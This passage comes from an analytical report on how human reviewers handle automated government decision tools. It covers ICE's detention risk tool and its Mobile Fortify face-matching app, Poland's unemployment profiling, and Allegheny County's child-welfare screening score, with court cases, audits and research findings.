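The best record of what followed covers New York City and some nearby counties. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for its decision data in July 2018 and sued in December after receiving almost no response. In *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), Hausman analysed 20,433 decisions from the files that ICE eventually produced. He was then a doctoral student and had recently worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union. He gave evidence for the people suing ICE, but the figures come from ICE's own data. The last column covers people whom the tool rated low on both danger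 and flight risk.

| Year | Detained without bond | Bond set | Released | Share detained without bond | Same share, low on both risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,087 | 1,112 | 960 | 60% | 44% |
| 2014 | 2,336 | 559 | 1,025 | 60% | 35% |
| 2015 | 1,765 | 45 | 116 | 92% | 76% |
| 2016 | 1,439 | 1 | 84 | 94% | 58% |
| 2017 | 2,894 | 4 | 71 | 97% | 85% |
| 2018 | 3,242 | 1 | 45 | 99% | 97% |
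| 2019 (to September) | 1,611 | 1 | 35 | 98% | 96% |

For the whole group, the biggest change came in 2015, under Obama. The tool recommended bond in 21 percent of cases until mid-February of that year. After that it never recommended bond again, supervisors almost completely stopped setting it, and releases fell sharply. The 2017 change mattered most for the small group with the lowest risk, who by then received most of the remaining release recommendations.

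The early rows show that ICE staff could be lenient. Up to June 2017, New York supervisors released 2,227 people, though the tool had recommended release for only 664. Nearly all of these releases came before the 2015 revision. Most of the others must have been cases that the tool had left to a supervisor, or in which it had recommended detention with or without bond. In the same period, ICE detained without bond at least 190 people whom the tool had rated low on both risks and recommended for release. Supervisors were using their discretion in both directions.

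In 2017, officers' dissent was again followed by a revision of the tool. In January Trump ordered much broader immigration enforcement, and in February the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, told officers to carry it out. Koulish and Evans found that New York's override rate for people rated a low danger rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May. In June ICE removed the release recommendation, and the rate quickly fell. They conclude that officers "trained" the algorithm through their dissent. It is at least as likely that the officers and the people who maintained the software were responding to the same instructions from above.

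After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers could still propose it and supervisors could still order it. For the lowest-risk New Yorkers, the tool usually made no recommendation, although some accounts, including NYCLU's, say it recommended detention for everyone. In 2018, it referred 144 of the 163 people in this group to a supervisor and marked the other 19 for detention. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond. In most of these cases, a supervisor could have chosen release without overriding a recommendation, so the effort of writing a justification cannot explain why so few did.

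### A natural experiment

Hausman's 2025 article estimates how much the June 2017 change affected decisions, using a regression discontinuity in time, which compares outcomes just before and just after a sudden change. People detained in early June were probably much like those detained in late May, and they faced the same officers and the same law. If releases dropped abruptly on the day ICE changed the software, the software is the likely cause, because a gradual trend, such as a harsher mood after the election, would not produce a sharp break.

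The chance of release, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

This is strong evidence that software can change what officials do even when they can still ignore it, but weaker evidence about why. On the same day, ICE removed the release recommendation, altered the flight-risk scores and cut the share of cases referred to a supervisor by two-thirds. Hausman cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. The data contain no demographic information, so he could not test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. The method also assumes that nothing else important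 changed at ICE in the same few days.

Automation bias does not explain the officers' behaviour well. If they had trusted the tool too much, they would have followed its release recommendations, but they rejected most of those and followed it when it recommended detention. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain this pattern. A judge who sets bail does not work for the prosecutor, whereas an ICE officer answers to a supervisor in the same agency. Officers may have taken the removal of the release option as a sign of what management wanted.

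### Steering reviewers through the default

An agency that wants different decisions can issue an instruction, which officials can read, question, leak or refuse. It can also change the software's recommendation, which stands unless someone intervenes. Reviewers can still formally override the recommendation, but doing so is slower, more conspicuous and harder to defend if something goes wrong.

Both administrations tried to influence officers through the RCA's recommendations. Obama's appointees hoped that recommending release would make officers more lenient, but officers overrode so many of these recommendations that ICE changed the scoring. The 2017 change, which stopped the tool from recommending release, suited what many officers already wanted, and it worked. Defaults therefore seem to influence reviewers most when reviewers don't strongly want to resist them. This is reassuring only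 if one trusts the reviewers' inclinations.

Changing a default can also make official refusal harder, because the legal protection for refusing depends on an unlawful order. A supervisor told in writing to detain everyone could point to regulations that require ICE to consider each eligible person's case individually. If an option is instead removed from a drop-down menu, he has no order to refuse. He can still release people one at a time, but he can't object to the policy until he notices it, and if he sees only his own cases, he might think the repeated recommendations to detain are a coincidence.

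Elected governments are entitled to change detention policy, and a central tool is an efficient way to apply a change evenly. If ICE had announced in June 2017 that it would detain more people, and explained how officers should still assess each one, critics could have challenged the decision immediately in Congress and the courts. Hausman therefore recommends only that agencies make policy changes of this kind openly, as they should any other.

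### The inspector general audits the releases

In June 2024 the DHS inspector general published an audit of the RCA covering fiscal years 2022 and 2023, under President Biden. The audit, summarised by the trade outlet HSToday, found that ICE had not completed required assessments for 43 percent of detained people in 2022 and 33 percent in 2023. New York and Newark completed every assessment in 2023, while Houston completed about 31 percent and Denver about 25 percent. Officers in Houston said each field office could "do things their way". The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had never replaced it. The tool stopped recommending release five months after that office disbanded.

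Over the two years, the RCA recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3 percent. By subtraction, ICE completed assessments for about 338,000 detained people, nearly the same as the number of detention recommendations. The two figures may count people differently, but the tool appears to have still been recommending detention for practically everyone it scored.

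The auditors then sampled 266 of the releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified their decision in 190 (71 percent). This is a failing, because 328 of the 11,754 people released were rated a high danger to the public, and anyone harmed by one of them would want to know why ICE let that person go. A written reason also protects a careful officer if the release turns out badly.

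The sample included only decisions to release someone against the tool's advice. About 327,700 people stayed in detention as the tool had recommended, and HSToday mentions no comparable check on whether anyone had justified those decisions. The tool's original design required an explanation only for disagreement. Yet the law requires an individual decision for anyone eligible for release, whether the outcome is release or detention. If the auditors had also sampled 266 detentions and asked what the supervisor had considered besides the recommendation, they might well have found an even higher failure rate.

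The high flight-risk ratings given to 11,608 of the people released may also be misleading. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) analyzed data from 2012 to 2019 and found that most such ratings were automatic. The tool gave them to people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process, including asylum seekers with relatives in the country and good reasons to attend their hearings. If the scoring still worked that way in 2022, many of the 11,608 ratings reflected how people had entered the system and were weak evidence of whether they would flee.

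The inspector general recommended that ICE put an office in charge of the RCA and write a formal policy, including on how to document decisions, "especially when deviating" from the tool. ICE agreed to both. Requiring more paperwork for deviations would probably reduce them. Hausman cites research finding that after New York City police had to document each street stop more fully, they made fewer stops and found contraband in a higher share of their searches. That requirement added work for officers who wanted to stop someone, whereas ICE's rule adds work for officers who want to release someone. Requiring a short explanation for every decision would remove the imbalance, though busy supervisors might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

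### The New York lawsuit and the tool since

NYCLU used the New York figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action it filed with the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, in February 2020. The plaintiffs argued that the local ICE office had a secret policy of detaining nearly everyone, which breached its duty to decide each case individually. ICE denied having such a policy. That spring, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction that barred the blanket denial of release and required individual assessments.

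The case shows that outsiders need data on many decisions to challenge a policy that exists mainly as a software setting. A single file could not have proved the policy, since a supervisor might have had a good reason to detain that particular person. The plaintiffs had data on thousands of decisions only because NYCLU had already sued for it. By the time of the injunction, the tool had gone almost three years without recommending release.

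ICE has since satisfied the inspector general on the formal policy, but the recommendation to put an office in charge of the tool remains open. The law around the RCA has also changed. In July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, even if they had lived there for decades, and the Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the same reading in September. Many federal judges rejected it over the following months. Where the reading applies, a low risk score makes little difference because the supervisor no longer has the ordinary power to release them. Risk scoring remains controversial among immigration lawyers. *Detained by Design* (Khanal 2026) argues that such algorithms undermine justice in humanitarian cases.

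### Could an ICE officer refuse?

ICE supervisors had authority, one of the five things a reviewer needs in order to refuse. They could reject any recommendation in the software and, on paper, needed no approval from anyone above them. The officers who ran the assessments had less authority. They could only propose a different outcome, and after June 2017 supervisors rejected their proposals for release more often.

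The officer and supervisor had better information than reviewers of many automated systems. The officer had usually met the person, and the supervisor could open every factor behind the score. But the "flight risk" label became misleading once it mostly meant a recent date of entry, and neither reviewer could tell from a single file that the tool had stopped recommending release for anyone.

ICE must make its first custody decision within 48 hours of an arrest, but that deadline gives little indication of how many minutes a supervisor spends on each file. Koulish and Calvo assume that reading a file and writing a dissent take effort, so they expected officers to dissent less when their offices were busier. Their results were mixed. As caseloads rose, the punitive gap shrank slightly in one version of the tool and grew in another.

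The figures cannot show whether a supervisor chose detention because he feared reprisal against his career or because he sincerely thought it was right. ICE supervisors had no independence comparable to a judge's, and after early 2017 anyone who kept releasing people was visibly out of step with the department's leaders.

An officer's refusal also had little effect because the person was already in custody. A supervisor could end the detention by choosing release, but an officer who only withheld her agreement changed nothing, since the person stayed in custody and her supervisor could confirm the detention over her objection. If the default had been release unless a named official gave a written reason for detention, her refusal to give one would have had much more effect.

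## Mobile Fortify: when an agency treats a face match as definitive

ICE supervisors who doubt the detention tool's score can see the factors behind it and override it. Officers on the street now use a newer tool, Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. ICE officials have reportedly said that these officers need not question its results. An officer operates the app at every use, so there is always a human in the loop, but whether that officer has anything to decide depends on how much weight the agency gives a match.

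### From a face to a name

The officer photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to CBP, the border agency that developed the app. According to *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry for the app in DHS's AI inventory, CBP's systems compare the face with existing records and return "possible matches" with biographic information. The app can also take fingerprints with the camera and read the text on identity documents. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. CBP runs the matching software, from the Japanese company NEC, and ICE has not tested or evaluated it.

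404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that a search can return a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has decided they should be deported. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that an internal DHS Privacy Threshold Analysis, a first check on systems that collect personal data, more tentatively lists "possible citizenship status" among the results. The analysis also states that ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan. CBP keeps every photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen or matches no one.

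### Why a search can find the wrong person

A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in her passport. Mobile Fortify compares a face with a huge collection of photographs, which gives it far more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

Suppose, using an invented error rate, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. Such a mistake would almost never happen at the passport gate. But if an officer scans someone who is not in a database of 200 million images, the software makes 200 million comparisons, and about 18 percent of such searches will return at least one stranger. If the software were ten times as accurate, the share would fall to about 2 percent, which is still roughly 2,000 in every 100,000 such searches.

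Real error rates are harder to predict because relatives and people of similar age and background look more alike than random strangers. CBP could require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, but the software would then miss more people who are in the database. The collection may also be larger than the manuals suggest. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

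Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, notes that photos taken on a handheld phone are more likely than those from CBP's border equipment to have the poor image quality that causes errors. He adds that face recognition is less accurate for women and for people with darker skin.

The app can also identify the right person but give the wrong status, for example if the record dates from before she became a citizen. Her naturalisation certificate would show the mistake at once, but only if the officer was willing to consider it.

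### One woman, two wrong names

The best-documented misidentification is that of a woman called M-J-M-A- in court papers, whom ICE arrested in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai later wrote that an officer ran her photograph through Mobile Fortify and got a "similar person", but "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and that a second search returned someone else. The judge observed that nothing short of fingerprinting would provide certainty. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on a CBP official's testimony, that both names were wrong.

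The officer was right to doubt the match, but this did little to help the woman, who was already in custody. ICE moved her to a detention centre in another state the same day and released her within days, after her lawyers had gone to court.

One case cannot establish an error rate, and other examples are weaker evidence. In a November 2025 letter to DHS, the privacy organisation EPIC and 24 other groups cited the case of a US citizen whom the authorities had wrongly judged deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity" (EPIC, 2025). But that case was reported in April 2025, a month before ICE started using the app.

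M-J-M-A-'s lawsuit led to an injunction in February 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the injunction bars warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first makes an individual finding of probable cause that the person is likely to escape before ICE can get a warrant. ICE must also document each such arrest and report to the court every 30 days. The government appealed in April.

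The injunction doesn't restrict the app, but it does require officers to judge whether a person will run away, and a face match can't show that even when it correctly identifies the person. The court has had trouble enforcing this requirement. OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026) reports that an ICE officer admitted at a September hearing that he had written false information in an arrest report. By early November, Kasubhai had found that immigration officers were not complying, according to Adame's *Judge cites Eugene detainee's testimony in finding ICE not compliant* (2026).

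### Where "definitive" comes from

In 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, from October 2025, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told lawmakers that an apparent match in Mobile Fortify is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He says they also told lawmakers that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. According to Thompson, the app's developers at CBP never intended or tested it for such use.

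This evidence is second-hand. ICE has published no instruction in these words, and the one leaked instruction that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records is much vaguer. It directed deportation officers to use the app "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", which leaves open what they should do when a document contradicts the app. Many later accounts repeat the word "definitive", but they add little support because some, such as EPIC's letter, cite the same 404 Media article. Still, Thompson's account is specific, and he attributed it to the officials themselves.

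DHS has neither accepted nor rejected it. The department told 404 Media that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, it later told The Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" with "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Such limits protect the data in the system but leave open what an officer should do when a woman's face matches one name and her birth certificate gives another.

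An officer could reasonably decline to treat a birth certificate as conclusive, because it has no photograph to show that it belongs to the person holding it, and the officer cannot easily tell on the street whether it is genuine. That doubt is a reason to check further, ideally with fingerprints. According to the tracking project's summary, the privacy document provides for fingerprints when the face search finds no match, so a false match could lead an officer to skip the better test.

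### How other agencies treat a match

CBP's own rules for travellers give a match less weight. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks federally issued identity documents, according to EPIC's letter, which cites a federal regulation from October 2025. The Transportation Security Administration does the same at airports. The letter's signatories knew of no other US law enforcement agency with a policy of treating a face match as final.

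CBP agents have also used face recognition away from the border, where the traveller rules may help little. In a video that 404 Media describes, apparently from Chicago, a boy on a bike tells Border Patrol agents that he was born in the United States but has no identification on him. One agent asks another, "can you do facial?" The second agent scans the boy's face and asks him to confirm his name. The video ends there, so it does not show how much weight the agents gave the result.

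According to Stanley, police departments generally say they use a match only to generate leads, and that officers should always verify a person's identity by other means. But EPIC's letter cites a January 2025 Washington Post investigation into officers who ignored such standards after a match. Still, a department with a lead-only policy has at least told its officers to keep investigating, and an officer who refuses to make an arrest on a match alone can point to that policy.

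### The rule DHS used to have

DHS once had a similar rule. Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, barred the department from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. The limit was modest, since an officer could satisfy it by adding a weak second reason, but it did rule out treating a match as definitive on its own.

EPIC and its co-signatories asked DHS in November 2025 whether the directive still applied. According to the tracking project's summary, WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled its central privacy reviews before approving the app. DHS has since released no policy for the app despite requests from Congress, according to an advocacy report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

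An officer who wanted to refuse to make an arrest based only on a match could have cited the directive to a supervisor. Like M-25-21, the directive might not have counted as a "rule" that an employee may refuse to break, but it would have strengthened the officer's case. Without it, the officer has to rely on the Constitution and the immigration statutes, which still offer a good argument because the government cannot deport a citizen and a birth certificate is serious evidence of citizenship. But the officer would have to make that argument on the spot, against the apparent position of their agency.

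### More than 100,000 scans

Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. That would be roughly 400 scans a day since May 2025. It is unclear how many of the scans led to an arrest. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that face recognition was integral to an enforcement campaign in Minnesota earlier in 2026 that led to 4,000 arrests, by Minneapolis's estimate.

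DHS's inventory, published in January 2026, lists the app separately for ICE and CBP. FedScoop reported that both entries class it as high-impact and that it lacked several safeguards required by OMB's memorandum M-25-21. ICE's entry listed testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring protocols, the fail-safe and the appeals process as still in progress, eight months after officers had begun using the app. ICE repeated its answer about monitoring in the field for operator training, so the entry does not show whether officers had any training. The entry refers readers to CBP's for details of the models. DHS published no update by the April deadline for meeting the memorandum's requirements.

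Local police are starting to use similar tools. In November 2025, CBP launched Mobile Identify, an app for state and local officers who help enforce immigration law. According to the tracking project, the app responds to a scan by displaying an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go. An officer who sees only an instruction has much less to examine than one who sees a possible match and can question it. In June, Cox reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app for checking immigration status by face. Some local police already had access to ICE's technology, as Anderson reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

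As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ICE may treat a match as conclusive, and no published audit or new federal law appears to have settled the question. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, would normally be well placed to examine the app, but Biometric Update reports that the second Trump administration has left the board virtually incapacitated.

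### What is left for the officer to decide

An officer who gets a face match has to decide whether it is correct and, if so, whether to make an arrest. If the agency treats every match as definitive, it has already made the first decision. The officer may still have some choice about the arrest, but will make it assuming that the name and status are right.

According to Thompson, ICE said that officers *may* ignore a birth certificate, so an officer who believes the document could still release the person. But, as with the detention tool, release is the riskier choice for the officer. The agency's position excuses a mistaken arrest, while a supervisor can ask an officer who releases someone why they disregarded a match the agency treats as definitive. Pressure to make arrests also discourages release. In the Oregon case, an ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight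 arrests a day.

Even if ICE completed all the missing safeguards, they would not necessarily help. ICE could arguably meet M-25-21's training requirement by teaching officers that a match is definitive. Even when no exception applies, the EU's two-person check on biometric matches would add little protection if both officers had to accept the match. Monitoring has a similar weakness because, to count false matches, an agency needs officers to record the evidence that contradicts them, and officers who can ignore a birth certificate have little reason to record seeing one.

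## Poland's unemployment profiles and Allegheny County's child-welfare score: when reviewers disagree

ICE has reportedly told lawmakers that a face match is a definitive answer. Two older systems left more room for disagreement, at least on paper, because staff could override the computer's result. Poland used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people from 2014 to 2019, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored calls to its child-welfare hotline since 2016. Polish clerks hardly ever overrode the result, but Allegheny's staff often did, and a software fault let researchers check whether they had done so in the right cases.

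### Three profiles for the unemployed

When Poland's labour ministry began planning the scheme in 2012, more than two million people were registered as unemployed, and local labour offices could afford to help few of them. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent received active help such as training or a subsidised job. The law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90 percent of the unemployed, so in practice the staff chose whom to help. The offices belonged to local government, and the ministry could not order them to choose differently, but it could and did propose new laws and supply the software. The ministry wanted the profiles partly to limit the discretion of the same clerks who were supposed to check them.

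A Polish labour office recorded eight facts when someone registered, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. A computer-based interview added 15 more. Niklas explains in an article for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, a person's answer about the main obstacle to returning to work had to fit one of 22 options. The software turned the answers into a score and assigned the person one of three profiles.

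| Profile | Share of the unemployed | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | 65% | The widest choice of help, with sanctions for not cooperating |
| III | 33% | No duty to look for work, but no access to most programmes |

Suppose a woman has been out of work for three years because the last bus home leaves before the local factory's shift ends. None of the 22 answers quite fits, so the clerk picks the closest one, and the software puts her in profile III. She can't apply for the travel help offered under profile II. A clerk who has just heard about the bus is well placed to correct the profile.

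The woman could do little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the scheme gave unemployed people no right to appeal against their profile, which left the clerk as the main safeguard. The scheme used simple fixed rules, so it would not count as AI under the US memoranda, but the clerk was in much the same position as a required reviewer.

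### Why clerks kept the computer's answer

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. By its count, clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Their reasons for leaving profiles alone included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective, though only the last of these is automation bias.

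Niklas adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. There was also little to gain from moving the woman from profile III to profile II, because the office often had no money to run the programmes she could then have applied for. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish offices, argues that earlier research on human oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shape how well front-line staff oversee a system.

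The count may slightly understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who disliked the profile an interview was likely to produce could have picked a more favourable answer from the list, and no record of changed profiles would show it. But this helps only the person being interviewed, and it hides the problem from anyone who might fix the questionnaire.

A deeper fault was that the formula departed from the statute it was supposed to carry out, in ways that affected people's social and employment rights. Changing individual profiles could not correct this. To object, a clerk would have had to compare the law with the scoring rules and then reject profiles that the software had calculated as designed.

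Outside institutions ended Poland's unemployment profiling. Fundacja Panoptykon had called for a right of appeal and a firmer basis in law. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled that the profiling violated data protection standards. Its grounds were procedural and did not depend on how often clerks had disagreed with the computer's profiles. A later government withdrew the scheme.

### A score for each call to the hotline

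In Allegheny County, a teacher, relative or neighbour who is worried about a child calls a hotline. A call screener writes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records. After she submits the report, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a score from 1 to 20. She recommends whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor makes the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the score matters mainly for suspected neglect and other less clear-cut reports.

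The first version of the tool used two statistical models trained on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that the child would be placed in foster care, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the household. A foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, which a supervisor could override. The tool would count as AI under the US memoranda, but those do not bind a county.

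A reviewer who overrides a mandatory label spares the family an investigation but may leave a child in danger, while one who follows a wrong label sends an investigator to a home where nothing is wrong.

### The fault

After the launch in August 2016, the software miscalculated some of the facts used to calculate the score. Often it wrongly treated a number as zero, which could drop an adult's record from the calculation. Most of the scores that screeners saw were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and a smaller number were too high. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct facts in the county's database.

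It would be unethical to show staff wrong scores about real children as an experiment, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a case where it had happened by accident. They calculated the correct score for each call and compared it with the score on the screen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802. If screeners had simply followed the displayed scores, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was right.

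| Calls compared | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory, but the correct score was below the threshold | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels and 43 percent of the mistaken ones. They were even better at handling scores that were too low. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

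The tool influenced the staff's decisions. The county investigated about 45 percent of these calls both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. After the launch, it investigated 71 percent of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent. The staff seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, as the county wanted.

Even so, staff followed a mistaken mandatory label more often than not. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, since a child whose correct score was 17 is hardly low risk. But outside the highest scores, staff showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high, so their review protected mainly against missed investigations, not unnecessary ones.

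A "correct" score is also only what the model would have produced without the fault, and it may have been wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators found. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15 percent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they were not just agreeing with it. They may have been reacting to the same family history as the screener, but at least two people had read that history and drawn the same conclusion.

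The screeners probably did not notice that the scores were wrong. More likely, they read the file, formed a view and gave the score limited weight. This protected individual children but did not expose the fault, which lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). For two and a half years, staff corrected many of its effects one call at a time. They saw only a single number with no explanation, so they could not easily tell a broken calculation from an ordinary disagreement.

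### Later studies of the same office

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience explained the result, because many screeners had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. If so, the protection would fade as those screeners retired. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on the work of 76 screeners up to the end of 2019. The 11 senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, recommended more investigations than newer staff at any given score, and newer staff followed the score more closely. But the researchers found no evidence that senior staff were better at compensating for the fault. New screeners could read the same database, and perhaps they had also learned from the colleagues sitting next to them.

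*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines how the staff affected racial disparities. It calculates that if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high risk, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The staff's actual decisions produced a gap of 7.1 points.

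The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also credits the tool, saying research found that its introduction cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk calls from 10.6 to 1.8 percent. The two findings are compatible because one compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone, while the other compares staff before and after they got it. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, the overall gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the launch to 7.1 after it.

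It is much less clear whether people or the tool judged risk more accurately. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than staff using it. After the county sent them corrected data, the staff came out ahead by 2 points. They now think their figures support no conclusion either way. The measure is also doubtful because a child is much more likely to enter foster care if the county investigates, so a screener who decides against investigating may make her own prediction come true.

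For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, about five years after the score was launched. Staff described good reasons for overriding it. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low because the tool had no record of a visiting relative whom the caller described as a threat. Screeners also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

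But staff also knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode mandatory labels. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, and some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching". Some admitted that they had followed a score against their own judgment. Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious. Those who used the explanation to point out flaws in the tool felt that the replies only explained why the score was right. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

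Thirteen people in one office are too few to establish a trend, and people's beliefs about their own past behaviour are weak evidence. Still, the calls that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied date from 2016 and 2017, before staff had spent years under this pressure. Their result shows what the office could do then, but it may not describe the office today.

The tool has changed too. In December 2018, the county introduced a second version, with updates to the algorithm, the data and the policies around it (Allegheny County, 2019). According to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software now preselects "screen in" for high-risk calls. It preselects "screen out" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department reports that they regularly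 do. In October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use.

Reviewers' disagreement with these tools does not amount to official refusal of the policy. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing such scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores and ignored those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match the score. Yet Wildeman found no "principled resistance" to the tools.

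### What could explain the difference

The Polish and American figures are not directly comparable because Panoptykon counted changes among all profiles, while the 34 percent in Allegheny covers only calls with the strongest label. The two offices also differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Access to other information is the most likely explanation for when reviewers disagree. An Allegheny screener had heard the caller and read the family's records before the score appeared, so she could compare it with her own view. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, a team also heard the full account of the call before anyone consulted the score. In Poland, the interview that produced the profile was also the clerk's main chance to get to know the person. Unless she asked questions that the software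 did not need, she had little other information to check the profile against.

Time probably mattered as well. An Allegheny screener spent 25 to 35 minutes on an average call, including the report. Polish offices were short of staff, and clerks named lack of time as a reason for not changing profiles. A clerk with a queue outside can accept a profile immediately, but changing it takes more work.

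Training is a weaker explanation. Before the launch, Allegheny gave its staff a single three-hour training session. Years later, Kawakami and colleagues found that most staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had kept the details from them because it feared they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. One screener compared using the tool to "religious faith". The staff who compensated for the fault knew how to assess a family but had no special understanding of the algorithm.

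The need for a supervisor's approval explains less than one might expect. Screeners in Allegheny could not reject a mandatory label on their own, yet the office rejected a third of them. The supervisor already made the final decision on every call, so an override did not require a separate request. Needing approval may even have helped by spreading the responsibility. In Poland, clerks feared how their supervisors would react, and that can deter a change even where the rules permit it. A rule requiring approval probably does the most harm where supervisors prefer the computer's answer.

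Caseworkers in Allegheny have to investigate every call that the office screens in, and they complained to supervisors when staff followed a wrong score and sent them on pointless investigations. This gave supervisors a reason to override scores, which partly offset the pressure from the analytics team. In Poland, a wrong profile made no extra work for the clerk's colleagues, and the unemployed person it harmed had no right of appeal.

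### What an override rate can show

The override rate alone is little evidence of whether human review protects people. Reviewers who override a tool a third of the time are not necessarily doing better than those who override it one time in a hundred. ICE officers overrode most of the detention tool's release recommendations, and few people would call that protection.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 50 wrong. A careful reviewer reverses 40 decisions, correcting 30 errors and creating 10. Another reviewer reverses 40 decisions at random. Since 5 percent of all the decisions are wrong, she can expect to correct two errors.

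| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | About 2 |
| Correct outputs reversed | 10 | About 38 |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 20 | About 48 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | About 86 |

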